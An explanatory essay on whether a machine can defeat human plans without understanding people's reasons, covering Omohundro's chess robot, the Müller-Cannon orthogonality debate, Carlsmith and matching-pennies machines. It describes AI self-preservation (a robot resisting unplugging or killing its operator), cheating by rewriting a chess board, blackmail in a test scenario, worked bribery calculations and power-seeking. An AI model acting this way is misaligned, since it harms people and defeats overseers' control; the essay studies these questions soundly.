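# Can a machine defeat human plans without understanding the reasons behind them?

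## The argument, and what "understanding" can mean

AI alignment research tries to make artificial systems act as people intend. Much of it deals with machines that might pursue a goal at people's expense. Some human plans stand in the way of such a goal, and a machine that is good enough at pursuing it will make them fail. On one view, the machine needs to understand very little about the people it defeats. It must know how likely they are to act in various ways and which of its own moves would frustrate their plans, but not why they act as they do. Opponents of this view argue that people adapt, so a machine with no idea of their reasons would fail as soon as they tried something new, and a machine that could keep up with them would have to understand them.

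This disagreement is partly about what machines can do and partly about the word "understand", which can mean anything from keeping a table of frequencies to having conscious insight into another person's motives. "Outmanoeuvre" is easier to define. A machine outmanoeuvres a plan when it acts so that the plan fails or ends up serving the machine's goal, whether or not the machine contains any representation of the plan.

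### The argument in steps

The argument starts from a thin notion of intelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. He describes the usual practice of AI research as building machines that optimise and then putting objectives into them. An optimiser is a system or process that selects actions by how well they score on a fixed measure. Russell does not lay the argument out step by step, but his definition suggests this reconstruction:

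1. The machine has a goal, meaning a measure by which it ranks outcomes.
2. It has a probability for each action that people might take.
3. It has an estimate, for each of its own moves, of how likely that move is to make each of those actions fail.
4. From these it can calculate which move serves its goal best, and it makes that move.
5. None of this includes a representation of why people act as they do.
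6. So a machine can defeat human plans without understanding the reasons behind them.

Write $p(a)$ for the probability that a person attempts action $a$, and $f(a,m)$ for the probability that $a$ fails if the machine makes move $m$. If the goal is simply that people's attempts fail, the best move is the one with the highest value of

$$\sum_a p(a)\, f(a,m).$$

The sum has no term for reasons. The calculation is sound, but it assumes that somebody can supply the list of actions. The rules do that in a board game, but in a dispute between a machine and a government nobody can write the list beforehand, and a plan missing from it gets no probability. Failure is also hard to estimate. A person whose first attempt fails will often try something else, so $f$ has to count an attempt as a failure only if the person does not reach the same goal by another route.

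### A program that keeps subscribers

An invented example shows how much depends on that second try. Of 100 customers who plan to cancel a subscription, 70 phone and 30 use the website. The company's retention program can obstruct one of these channels, for example with an endless phone queue or a web form that keeps failing. Based on frequency alone, it should obstruct the phone line, since more than twice as many customers use it.

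But suppose that 80% of obstructed callers go to the website and cancel there, while only 10% of obstructed website users call and succeed. Obstructing the phone then sends 56 of the 70 callers to the website and stops 14. Obstructing the website sends 3 of its 30 users to the phone and stops 27, almost twice as many, even though fewer people use it. Obstructing the phone would stop more people only if fewer than about 61% of callers switched.

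The program can find this out by trial. It randomly obstructs the phone for some customers and the website for others, then counts how many leave. Out of every hundred customers, 86 leave when it obstructs the phone and 73 leave when it obstructs the website. With 300 customers in each group, that 13-point gap is about four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between two such groups), so the program is very unlikely to pick the wrong channel by chance. It does not need to record who switched or know why anyone wanted to cancel.

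The rule that the program ends up with, "obstruct the website", is a very short policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. If the program receives a point for every customer who stays, those points are its reward, the number that training pushes it to increase. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to more reward more likely. A program that learns a game can practise through self-play, that is, by playing against copies of itself. In game theory, an equilibrium strategy belongs to a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, this means showing each sign at random a third of the time. Someone who plays this way won't lose on average to any opponent, even if they pay no attention to what the opponent does, but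 they won't win on average either.

The retention program, though, meets the same choice thousands of times and loses only one subscriber with each mistake. Suppose a consumer group publishes a form letter that cancels any subscription by post. The old frequencies and trial results become poor guides, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, and the program has to start its trials again. A manager who knew what the customers wanted could have guessed that many of them would use the letter. How much this advantage matters depends on how many failures the program can tolerate while it catches up. For a company with a steady stream of cancellations, the answer may be hundreds, but a machine that people will switch off after its first failed attempt can tolerate none, so it can't learn by trial and error.

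### Five things called understanding

The example has room for five different things that people call understanding.

| Sense | What it consists of | In the subscription case |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from frequencies | How often people do a thing in given circumstances, and nothing more | 70 customers phone, 30 use the website |
| Causal model | A representation of what would happen if the machine intervened, as distinct from what usually happens | Blocking the phone stops 14 people, blocking the website stops 27 |
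| Model of intentions | A representation of what a person is trying to achieve, used to predict what they will do | The caller wants the subscription to end, so she will look for another way to end it |
| Grasp of reasons | Knowledge of why a person holds a goal and what would count for or against it in their eyes | She is leaving because the price went up, and a discount might keep her |
| Conscious comprehension | The experience of understanding | Hearing her complaint and being aware of what it means |

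They are not levels that each include the ones below. For example, a clerk who has talked to every departing customer may know all their reasons and still block the wrong channel, because he has never measured how many callers switch.

In its short form, the argument says that a machine needs to know only how likely people's actions are and which moves frustrate them. Knowing which moves make an action fail is already causal knowledge, because it means knowing what would happen if the machine intervened. Past records of how often things happen don't supply that knowledge by themselves. For example, a company's logs might show that more people cancel on days with long phone queues, when a price rise causes both the queues and the cancellations. A program that used the logs to decide what to do would shorten the queues to keep customers, and would lose more of them.

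In step 3 of the argument, then, the machine has a causal model, though a meagre one. The retention program needs only two averages from a trial. The machine may not even hold the causal information itself. A policy trained by reinforcement learning might obstruct the website without storing any forecast, because the trials during training had already shaped its behaviour. That is one reason theorists have tried to prove that an agent able to adapt to changed surroundings must contain a model of them.

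A model of intentions is useful where there are no records of past behaviour. A customer who has never met a jammed phone line has no history of how she responds to one, but anybody who represents her as trying to cancel can make a fair guess. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, which means attributing beliefs and desires to others and using them to predict what those people will do. A machine's success may not show whether it has this ability. *To Cooperate Better, Robots Need to Think About Hidden Agendas*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes two robots that play air hockey. The shooting robot aims away from the spot where the goalie last blocked it. Over repeated rounds, the goalie robot learns this habit and uses it to draw shots towards the place where it blocks best, until it stops more than 90% of them. The results with a human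 shooter are similar but weaker. The article describes the goalie as coming to understand its opponent's policy, but the goalie could do all this with a model of how each block changes the next shot, without representing the shooter's wish to score.

Someone who knows a person's reasons has options besides obstruction. The retention program can only get in the customer's way, whereas someone who knows that she objects to the price can change her mind with a discount, and someone who knows that she is moving abroad has no need to offer one. But an agent can know a reason without being moved by it. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, one commenter imagined an agent that would answer quiz questions about suffering correctly but act without caring about it. The discussion concerned a paper by the philosophers Müller and Cannon, who hold that an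 intelligence general enough to escape human control could also reflect on its goals. Whether or not they are right, a better grasp of people's reasons could just as well make a machine a more effective opponent as a kinder one.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for success that does not depend on insight. He applied it to natural selection, which produces well-adapted organisms although nobody designs them, and to Alan Turing's computing machines, which do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Russell's example of the bacterium *E. coli* also fits. The bacterium swims for longer when the glucose around it increases and tumbles more when the glucose decreases, so it finds food without a brain. But Russell points out that if someone builds an environment in which every glucose gradient leads to phenol, which is poisonous to *E. coli*,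 the bacterium will keep following the gradients because it never learns. Both sides of the argument can use this example, since the bacterium does well in surroundings like the ones that shaped it but has no defense against anyone who has worked out how it steers.

### Defeating a plan by reasoning about goals

Programmers have also built machines of the opposite kind. *The Counterplanning Process* (Carbonell, 1979) describes POLITICS, a program that read short English accounts of international conflicts and worked out how each side might thwart the other. It contained a ranking of each political actor's goals and about forty general strategies for blocking a plan or getting around a block. Each strategy applied when the two sides' goals and plans met its conditions.

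His simplest illustration is a guard who wants to stop a prisoner from escaping. The guard first tries to find out the prisoner's plan, perhaps by asking or threatening him. If that fails, he considers what he would do in the prisoner's place. If stealing the keys seems like a reasonable plan, he removes something the plan depends on by keeping the keys away from the prisoner. If he can't think of any plan, he takes a general precaution, such as pointing a gun at the prisoner, so that the prisoner can't both escape and stay alive. He then watches for a new plan and starts again, and he gives up if blocking the prisoner would be worse for him than an escape.

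Even the gun depends on the prisoner's goal of staying alive. The prisoner can also consider why the guard is blocking him. If the guard does it for the wages, a bribe may work. If the guard has a more important goal, the prisoner can threaten it, for example by convincing him, truthfully or not, that the prison is about to blow up. A machine that only knew how often guards leave doors unlocked could not arrive at either idea.

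POLITICS had a detailed model of intentions, including which goals served which others, but it had no information about why anyone would hold the top goals or what might persuade them to give those goals up. When given the outlook of a conservative American policy maker, the program concluded that the Panama Canal treaty was bad for the United States because Russia would try to control the canal. Asked why the United States should worry about that, it answered that Russia wanted to control the world. It could not explain any further, because world domination was simply the chief Soviet goal in the conservative model. In the liberal model, Carbonell replaced that goal with the preservation of world peace, and the same reasoning process produced different advice.

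One of Carbonell's rules covers the subscription example, so his method can be compared with trial and error there. Under this rule, an actor whose plan is blocked should switch to another means to the same end, unless switching would be harder than fighting the block. A program with this rule could predict, before any trial, that obstructed callers will turn to the website, which is an advantage over the frequency table. But the rule applies equally to website users, who can turn to the phone, and the right choice of channel depends on the difference between 80% and 10%. The program could derive that difference from the rule only if someone specified how hard each channel is for each kind of customer to use. Otherwise it would have to run the trial, just as a program without the rule does.

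Carbonell also thought that his strategies worked better for explaining actions than for predicting them. After the United States supported Israel in the 1973 war, Arab states imposed an oil embargo. To predict this from the two sides' goals, a program would have to generate and test a vast number of possible countermeasures, which he considered too slow and unlike human thought. He thought it more sensible to wait for the action and then find the strategy that explained it. He observed that few people had foreseen the embargo, but the reasons were clear to almost everyone once it came.

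Goals leave too many possibilities open, and other information, such as past frequencies, is needed to narrow them down. This is a problem for the view that knowing people's reasons is what makes them predictable, since a machine has to act before a plan succeeds in order to block it. Carbonell gave worked examples but no success rate, so his report is good evidence of what reasoning about goals requires, but very little evidence of how well it would work against a live opponent.

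### Does the machine have to be conscious?

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle proposed the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent answers by following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. The person understands none of it, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In 2014 he applied the same idea to machines that might turn on people, in a review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the review at length. Searle wrote that if the worry is about a maliciously motivated superintelligence, the malice has to be real, and "Without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real." He argued that computers have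 no beliefs, desires or motivations, so there is no real danger of their rising up by themselves, though he allowed that a conscious person could program robots to kill everyone in sight.

In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) disagreed with Searle, arguing that the danger lies in what a machine does, whether or not it is conscious. He noted that computers that drive cars can already hurt people without any malice. One danger he listed is that a machine might modify the source of approval for its actions, for instance by modifying the humans who give it.

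Two other philosophers had taken the same position before the review appeared. In his book, Bostrom calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia" (the felt qualities of experience), and he adds in a note that he makes no assumption about whether a machine could have true intentionality. Searle was reviewing this book, so these words are not a reply to him, but they show that he was attacking a premise Bostrom had not used. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers responded to Searle's older objections by proposing to measure intelligence wholly by behaviour. He argued that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they are truly conscious or intelligent. Replying to Forumite in *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), a commenter quoted this passage and added that the comparison Searle uses to support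 his claim, between human thought and a laptop's spell-checker, cannot show what every possible computer lacks.

Russell asks us to imagine analysing a program's code and finding that, when it runs, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan that defeats its opponent. If somebody then told us that the code also produces consciousness, our prediction would not change, because we based it on the code. A post on the Oxford University Press blog argues that Searle's conclusion about a robot uprising fails even if we accept the Chinese room argument. The central thesis of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is that catastrophic risk requires neither consciousness nor hostility.

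Searle himself conceded nearly everything on the narrow question of defeating plans. He wrote that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes, and one of his examples was winning at chess, which consists largely of making another person's plans fail. He would no doubt object to the word "goal" in step 1 of the argument, since on his view a computer has no goals. But the remaining steps still follow if we replace "goal" with "a score by which the program ranks its moves".

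His point still has some force on other questions. If he is right about consciousness, a machine could defeat people any number of times without showing that it comprehends them, and words such as "malice" and "deceit" would be literally false of it, even if they described the effect on its victims well. The blame would also have to fall on someone else. A retention program that traps 27 customers in a broken web form bears them no ill will, and a customer should complain to whoever decided what the program would be rewarded for.

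## An imagined Go program that looks beyond the board

A chess program makes its opponent's plans fail, but only on the board. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who defined intelligence much as Russell does, argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, that a sufficiently powerful chess robot would also act outside the game. It would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, because it couldn't win games once it was off. It would also break into other computers to copy itself, and it would steal resources, all without anyone programming it to do so.

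*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win if somebody unplugs it, so preventing that becomes a subgoal. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a motive to kill him, and nothing in its goal counts against murder. It also has a motive to rob banks, because money would pay for chess books and tutors.

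The robot needs to estimate whether the roboticist will try again to unplug it, much as the retention program needed to know how many obstructed callers would switch to the website, but it doesn't need to know why he wants to. Omohundro's argument holds whether that estimate comes from the past behaviour of roboticists or from a model of what this one is trying to do. But the robot must also know things it could not learn from chess: that there is a roboticist, that he can reach the plug, and that without power it will play no more games.

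### The bribe and the dilemma

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, a real Go program, and list fourteen thoughts it might have. On their reading, people who warn about AI assume that the program can access four of these thoughts but not the other ten. The four include "I can win if I pay the human a bribe", which leads the program to rob a bank, and the thought that killing all humans would improve its chances. The other ten include the thought that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, and "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Müller and Cannon find this division arbitrary.

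The list illustrates their objection to what they take to be the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction. The first premise of that argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If both premises are true, a machine that nobody controls could have almost any goal, including one that would lead to human extinction.

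Müller and Cannon object that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, the ability to perform well across virtually all domains. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal without judging the goal. They accept each premise in its own sense of the word, but then the conclusion doesn't follow. If the word keeps one sense throughout, they argue, one of the premises is false. A purely instrumental intelligence would stay within its task and wouldn't pose this threat, while an intelligence general enough to go beyond its task should also be able to reconsider its goal.

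### What keeps a program on the board

Programs already play Go better than any person without endangering anybody. Müller and Cannon ask what would have to change for one to become dangerous. They doubt that more skill at the game would be enough, since a chess program has no information about the rest of the world, not even what the pieces look like.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, had already made a similar objection to Omohundro. Its author doubts, much as Searle did, that programs have goals at all, but the main objection doesn't depend on this. It is that a program's goal has meaning only inside its search space, the set of options that programmers define for it to search. Robbing a bank is not a chess move, so a chess program would never evaluate it, however much computing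 power it had. The author thinks that imagining a program with a wider search space begs the question, since people who teach chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent.

The objection is right about a program that can only output legal moves. It also counts against Omohundro's lecture, which claimed that every system discussed at that conference would develop dangerous drives as it learned and improved itself. But it has little force against a robot whose builders give it wider options, and builders don't always know how wide those options are. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), points out that programs that learn video games often find ways to collect points without playing as intended, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely. These programs stayed within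 their search space, but it contained options that nobody had thought of.

Müller and Cannon describe the difficulty in terms of the frame problem, which in its most general form is the problem of specifying what is relevant in a situation. Human chess players normally treat the position of the pieces as relevant and the opponent's bank balance as irrelevant, but they can widen this frame whenever they like. An adult playing a young child might decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

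Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and his problem of fighting and staying alive remains roughly the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battlefield changes, and she may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon argue that calling both of them problem solvers hides this difference, and that a machine would need the general's ability before it could threaten humanity.

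The difference is real, but the general doesn't support the other half of their dilemma. She gives up the battle to win the war, but she never asks whether the war is worth winning. A machine like her could leave the Go board and rob a bank without changing its goal of winning at Go. The adult who lets the child win is a better example of someone reconsidering a goal, although he may have wanted a pleasant afternoon all along and valued winning only as a means to it.

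Müller and Cannon also mention a doubt that bears more directly on whether a machine can defeat people without understanding them. Superintelligent skill at reaching goals, they write, would seem to require an understanding of the world that includes agents, intentions and ethical reflection on goals. They connect this with what the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called the singularity paradox, that people fear machines that are superintelligent yet "too dumb to possess common sense". But they grant that such a machine is possible and ask whether it would be dangerous. Their argument is mostly about whether a capable machine would keep its goal. Someone could agree that the machine would have to understand people and still expect it to keep its goal.

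### Would it change its mind?

People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon think that even a person brought up to count grains of sand could do this, and they see no reason why a more intelligent machine could not.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could change its goal but would hardly ever have a reason to. Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximise paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. While it is deciding, its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips. Switching would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Häggström considers all this reasoning instrumental, including the reflection on goals, and sees no need for a second kind of intelligence.

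He does describe a case in which the machine would switch goals. A more powerful machine captures it, reads its goal from its source code and gives it an ultimatum. If it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, its captor will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. The machine accepts, because accepting leads to more paperclips.

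This is a bribe combined with a threat, and it works without any understanding of reasons. The captor knows that the other machine wants paperclips, and the machine has no further reason for wanting them. The captor still needs to know how the other machine responds to threats because, as Häggström notes, the deal would probably fail with an agent that followed functional decision theory, which is partly intended to protect agents from blackmail. People usually have reasons for their goals, so a person's goal is a less reliable guide to what she would accept in exchange for it.

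Häggström also finds an ambiguity in the word "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible to a machine that can consider whether the thought is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. A superintelligence can by definition consider anything that people can, so all fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible to it. Strong accessibility depends on whether the thought is true, because a more intelligent machine is less likely to reach a false conclusion, such as that the moon is green cheese.

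He then applies this to the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. To a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing all humans leaves the number of wins unchanged, the thought is false, and a superintelligence would reject it because it is intelligent. By the same reasoning, it would reject the thought that some things matter more than its winning at Go.

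This assumes that "important" can only mean "important for the machine's goal". Häggström considers the alternative that objective moral truths exist. He thinks that the machine could work out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, or reduce the total of pleasure minus suffering, and still not care. It would care only if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it, but he concedes that it would defeat most of his argument. He also admits that his defence is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal.

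### Understanding without caring

Dung reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral knowledge. A superintelligence might give the best answers to questions about what one ought to do, and write the best ethics papers, without any motive to act on them.

Some philosophers, called moral internalists, would deny that this is possible. On the strong version of their view that Dung considers, nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. He cites a 2020 survey in which about 41% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, accepted or leaned towards some form of internalism. But he takes internalism to be a claim about which judgements count as moral. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then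 turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist would conclude that it had never made a genuine moral judgement. She might add that it didn't really understand morality, but it could still be very good at predicting people who do.

Dung quotes and answers a different suggestion from the philosopher Peter Railton, who proposed in 2020 that the capacities to respond to evidence and to ethically relevant features may have a common root. Railton pointed to cognitive deficits in psychopaths as support. If he is right, ethical sensitivity could be a deep feature of artificial systems with high general intelligence, and removing it could seriously damage their other abilities. As Dung reads him, moral abilities would by default develop together with the rest, though Railton doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

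Dung answers that moral abilities are still abilities. To undermine the orthogonality thesis, Railton would have to show that a system cannot have or learn certain problem-solving skills without particular final goals. Reinforcement learning gives some evidence against this, since programmers can train systems to excel at collecting almost any reward, however pointless. Dung leaves open whether the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks could also come from training on almost any reward.

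This answer works better against Müller and Cannon than against Railton. Müller and Cannon expect a machine that can reflect on its goal to revise it, but the ability to reflect doesn't supply a motive to revise. Railton suggests that systems that learn to understand people may also tend to acquire some concern for them. Understanding and concern are different things, but that doesn't show how often one occurs without the other. That is an empirical question, and success at video games is weak evidence about it. If Railton is right, a machine without understanding would also be at a disadvantage, because its lack of moral sensitivity would probably make it worse at other things too.

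Häggström and Dung argue that a machine could understand people and remain unmoved. Häggström even treats a superintelligence that cannot think about ethics as a contradiction in terms. The argument that a machine can defeat human plans without knowing the reasons behind them, however, requires a machine with no information about why anyone acts. If Häggström and Dung are right, understanding people's reasons would not stop a machine from defeating their plans, but it doesn't follow that a machine could defeat those plans without that understanding.

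The bribe in the Go story presupposes a lot of understanding. A bribe works only on someone who wants something more than she wants to win, so a program that reasons its way to one must already accept that some things are more important to her than winning at Go. This is one of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts, with "her" in place of "me". Others from the same group also matter as facts about the opponent. She may report the offer if she thinks an honest win is more honourable than a bought one, or take the money and play on if she sees nothing wrong with breaking a promise. The program can take all of this into account and still have no reservations about bribery.

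### The bribe without the understanding

Now suppose that the program has none of these beliefs about its opponent. It has a chat window, a bank account and figures from earlier games in which it made offers at random. After an offer, 30% of players resigned, 20% reported it and got the program disqualified, and 50% ignored it and played on. If $w$ is its chance of winning by ordinary play, an offer raises that chance whenever

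$$0.3 + 0.5w > w,$$

which is true as long as $w$ is below 60%. In an even game, the offer raises its chance from 50% to 55%. The program doesn't need to know what money is for or that anybody wants it. For players like those in the earlier games, having learned how offers change the chance of resignation is enough.

The program's old figures stop being enough when the players' circumstances change. Suppose the Go federation starts paying anyone who reports a bribe twice the amount of the offer. Now 5% of players resign, 80% report the offer and 15% ignore it. The program still relies on its old figures, so it makes the offer in an even game and cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 12.5%. Players took bribes because they wanted money, and they still want it, but the program never had any information about that goal. Someone who knew it would have seen at once that reporting now pays better.

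The original figures are also hard to get. Many Go programs learn through self-play, but a copy of the program has no use for money, so even millions of games against itself would contain no information about how people respond to a bribe. Records of human bribery are a poor substitute because people who give and take bribes hide it, and most recorded cases are ones that somebody discovered. A program that learned from those records might conclude that bribery nearly always ends in exposure. It could experiment on its opponents instead, but the experiment might end as soon as one of them reported an offer.

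Before its first attempt, the program has no frequencies at all. One standard way to estimate a probability from little data is Laplace's rule of succession. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the estimated chance of success is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

With no trials, this gives one half for both an offer of money and a remark about the weather, so the program has no reason to try money first. Suppose that it can send 1,000 different messages and that ten of them would make this player resign. If it picks one at random, it has a 1% chance of success. If it can keep trying without repeating itself, it will need about 91 attempts on average. A program that meets thousands of people online may be able to make that many attempts, but a program in a supervised match probably can't.

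Müller and Cannon's program also has to rob a bank before it can pay anyone. If the whole plan takes three steps and there are 1,000 options at each step, there are a billion possible sequences, and the program would have few chances to attempt a robbery and learn from the result. The frame problem therefore also affects a machine that learns by trial and error. The machine doesn't have to work out in advance what is relevant, but it will fail a great many times while it finds out.

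Someone could spare the program those failures by describing the players to it. Müller and Cannon describe instrumental superintelligence as a system that receives a goal and a formal description of its environment, then looks for the best solution. If the description included the price at which each player would resign, the program could calculate the right bribe, just as it calculates a strong move. But whoever wrote the description would already have had to understand the players, and nobody can describe a person completely the way they can write down the rules of Go.

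The program would need only a model of people's intentions to make a reasonable first attempt. If it represents people as wanting money, it can guess that offering them money is worth trying, even without knowing why they want it. Knowing the reasons would help it choose whom to approach. A player who needs money for her son's operation might accept an offer that would only insult a player who competes in memory of her teacher.

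### A model of the world

Some people who worry about AI risk imagine a machine that has such knowledge. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. His argument concerns highly capable systems that make plans and have what he calls strategic awareness: the models they plan with represent reasonably accurately what would result from gaining and keeping power over people and the world around them. He counts AlphaGo as a planner but, like Müller and Cannon, holds that its models don't extend beyond the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness.

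Strategic awareness is a demanding kind of causal model. Roughly, a system that has it can predict what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a person could. A person would do this by thinking about who would notice, what they would want and what they would try next. Carlsmith doesn't require the machine to reason this way or to represent the world in any particular way, as long as it behaves closely enough like a planner with such a model. So in principle, a machine that doesn't understand reasons at all could qualify. But it would have to predict people about as accurately as someone who understands reasons, in situations with few or no precedents, and Carlsmith doesn't explain how it could learn to do so.

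Some existing programs have tried to win a game by acting outside it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critical review from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses an experiment in which language models played chess against Stockfish, a powerful chess engine. o3 tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, and a DeepSeek model in 8%. This kind of cheating requires more knowledge of computer files than of people. Another experiment in the review is closer to the bribe. In a fictional office scenario, a model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair and used this to blackmail him. As Summerfield and colleagues point out, the experimenters had ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so the result shows that the model can produce blackmail but is weak evidence of how often it would do so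 elsewhere.

More serious cases followed, and in a technical report of August 2026 OpenAI concluded that agents it was testing had probably attacked another company's computer systems. All these systems are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Summerfield and colleagues note that this writing includes the schemes people use to deceive others and gain power, and they think it reasonable to assume that the models can copy and generalise them. This gives a language model a way around the problem of the first bribe. It has never offered anyone money, but it has learned from many accounts of people who did, and many of these explain why the other person accepted. People dispute whether that amounts to understanding, but it is far more than a table of how often people resign, so these incidents don't show what a machine with only the table could do.

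## Machines that won guessing games against people in the 1950s

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built two machines at Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone system. The machines beat people at matching pennies using little more than a table of how often people do things. In this game, a person secretly picks one of two options, such as left or right, and the machine guesses which. The machine gets a point if it guesses correctly; otherwise, the person does.

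This game comes close to the conditions the argument assumes. The rules specify the possible actions and which move defeats each one. A guess of "left" defeats only a pick of "left", so the machine just has to estimate which pick is more likely.

In *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, Hagelbarger (1956) presented his machine as a step towards computers that adjust to a changing environment. He thought such computers might be useful to a telephone industry whose many customers had "changing needs and desires", although his own machine had no information about anybody's needs or desires.

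### Shannon's eight situations

Shannon described his machine in a 1953 memo, which Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes at length. The machine records whether the person won or lost the round before last, whether they then repeated or changed their choice, and whether they won or lost the last round. This gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ situations. For each one, the machine stores whether the person next repeated or changed their choice the last two times it came up. If they did the same thing both times, the machine predicts they will do it again. Otherwise it guesses at random.

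After some play, the machine's memory of one person might look like this, with wins and losses counted from the person's side:

| Round before last | Choice in last round | Last round | Last two responses | Machine's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won | Repeated | Won | Repeat, repeat | Same as last pick |
| Won | Repeated | Lost | Change, change | The other option |
| Won | Changed | Won | Repeat, change | Random |
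| Won | Changed | Lost | Change, change | The other option |
| Lost | Repeated | Won | Repeat, repeat | Same as last pick |
| Lost | Repeated | Lost | Change, repeat | Random |
| Lost | Changed | Won | Repeat, repeat | Same as last pick |
| Lost | Changed | Lost | None yet | Random |

Suppose that this person picks left and wins, then picks left again and loses. This is the situation in the second row, where she has changed her choice both times before, so the machine guesses that she will pick right. If she picks left again, she wins the round, and the row becomes "change, repeat". The next time she is in that situation, the machine will guess at random.

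The table of responses has only sixteen yes-or-no entries. Shannon built the machine from relays, which are electrically operated switches. Its randomness came from rapidly rotating mechanical parts, according to LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*.

Hagelbarger's machine, which came first, also distinguished eight situations, but it defined them by its own wins, losses and guesses. Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) describe how it worked in *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*. Each situation had a counter, ranging from −3 to +3, that went up by one when the machine would have won by repeating its previous guess and down by one when it would have won by changing. The machine also remembered whether it had won each of the last two times in that situation. If it had won both, it followed the counter. If it had won one, it followed the counter with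 odds of three to one, and if it had won neither, it guessed at random. Its memory held only which of its own moves would have worked, and nothing about the person as such.

### What a habit is worth

Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3%, according to Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*. A machine that guessed at random would have won about 4,898, give or take 49. The extra 320 wins are more than six times that margin, so luck is not a serious explanation. But the advantage was small, and a person still had about a 47% chance of winning any single round.

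A modest habit is enough to produce a result like this. Suppose that a person repeats a winning choice 60% of the time and picks at random after a loss. A machine that predicts repetition after each of the person's wins is right in 60% of those rounds, and it is right half the time in the others. The person therefore wins 40% of the rounds that follow a win and 50% of those that follow a loss. If $x$ is the share of rounds that the person wins in the long run, then

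$$x = 0.4x + 0.5(1-x),$$

which gives about 45.5%. The machine wins the other 54.5%.

Shannon's machine would get less out of the same habit because it remembers only two responses. If a person repeats 60% of the time in some situation, their last two responses there will both be repeats 36% of the time, both be changes 16% of the time, and differ 48% of the time. The machine's chance of guessing correctly is then

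$$0.36 \times 0.6 + 0.16 \times 0.4 + 0.48 \times 0.5 = 0.52.$$

Against a 90% habit, the same calculation gives 82%. So the machine does well against strong habits and gains very little from weak ones.

The short memory also helps, because the machine drops old patterns quickly. When the engineers connected the two machines and let them play several thousand games, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45, although it had only about half as many relays. Hagelbarger attributed the win to its "agility". Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both machines in software and got a similar result, with Shannon's machine winning all ten 200-round games by an average of 112.8 to 87.2. In three of those games, it was behind after 50 rounds.

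### A player with no habits

The payoff table shows what happens when the person has no habits for the machine to exploit. The numbers are the machine's points, and the person's points are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

| | Machine guesses left | Machine guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| Person picks left | +1 | −1 |
| Person picks right | −1 | +1 |

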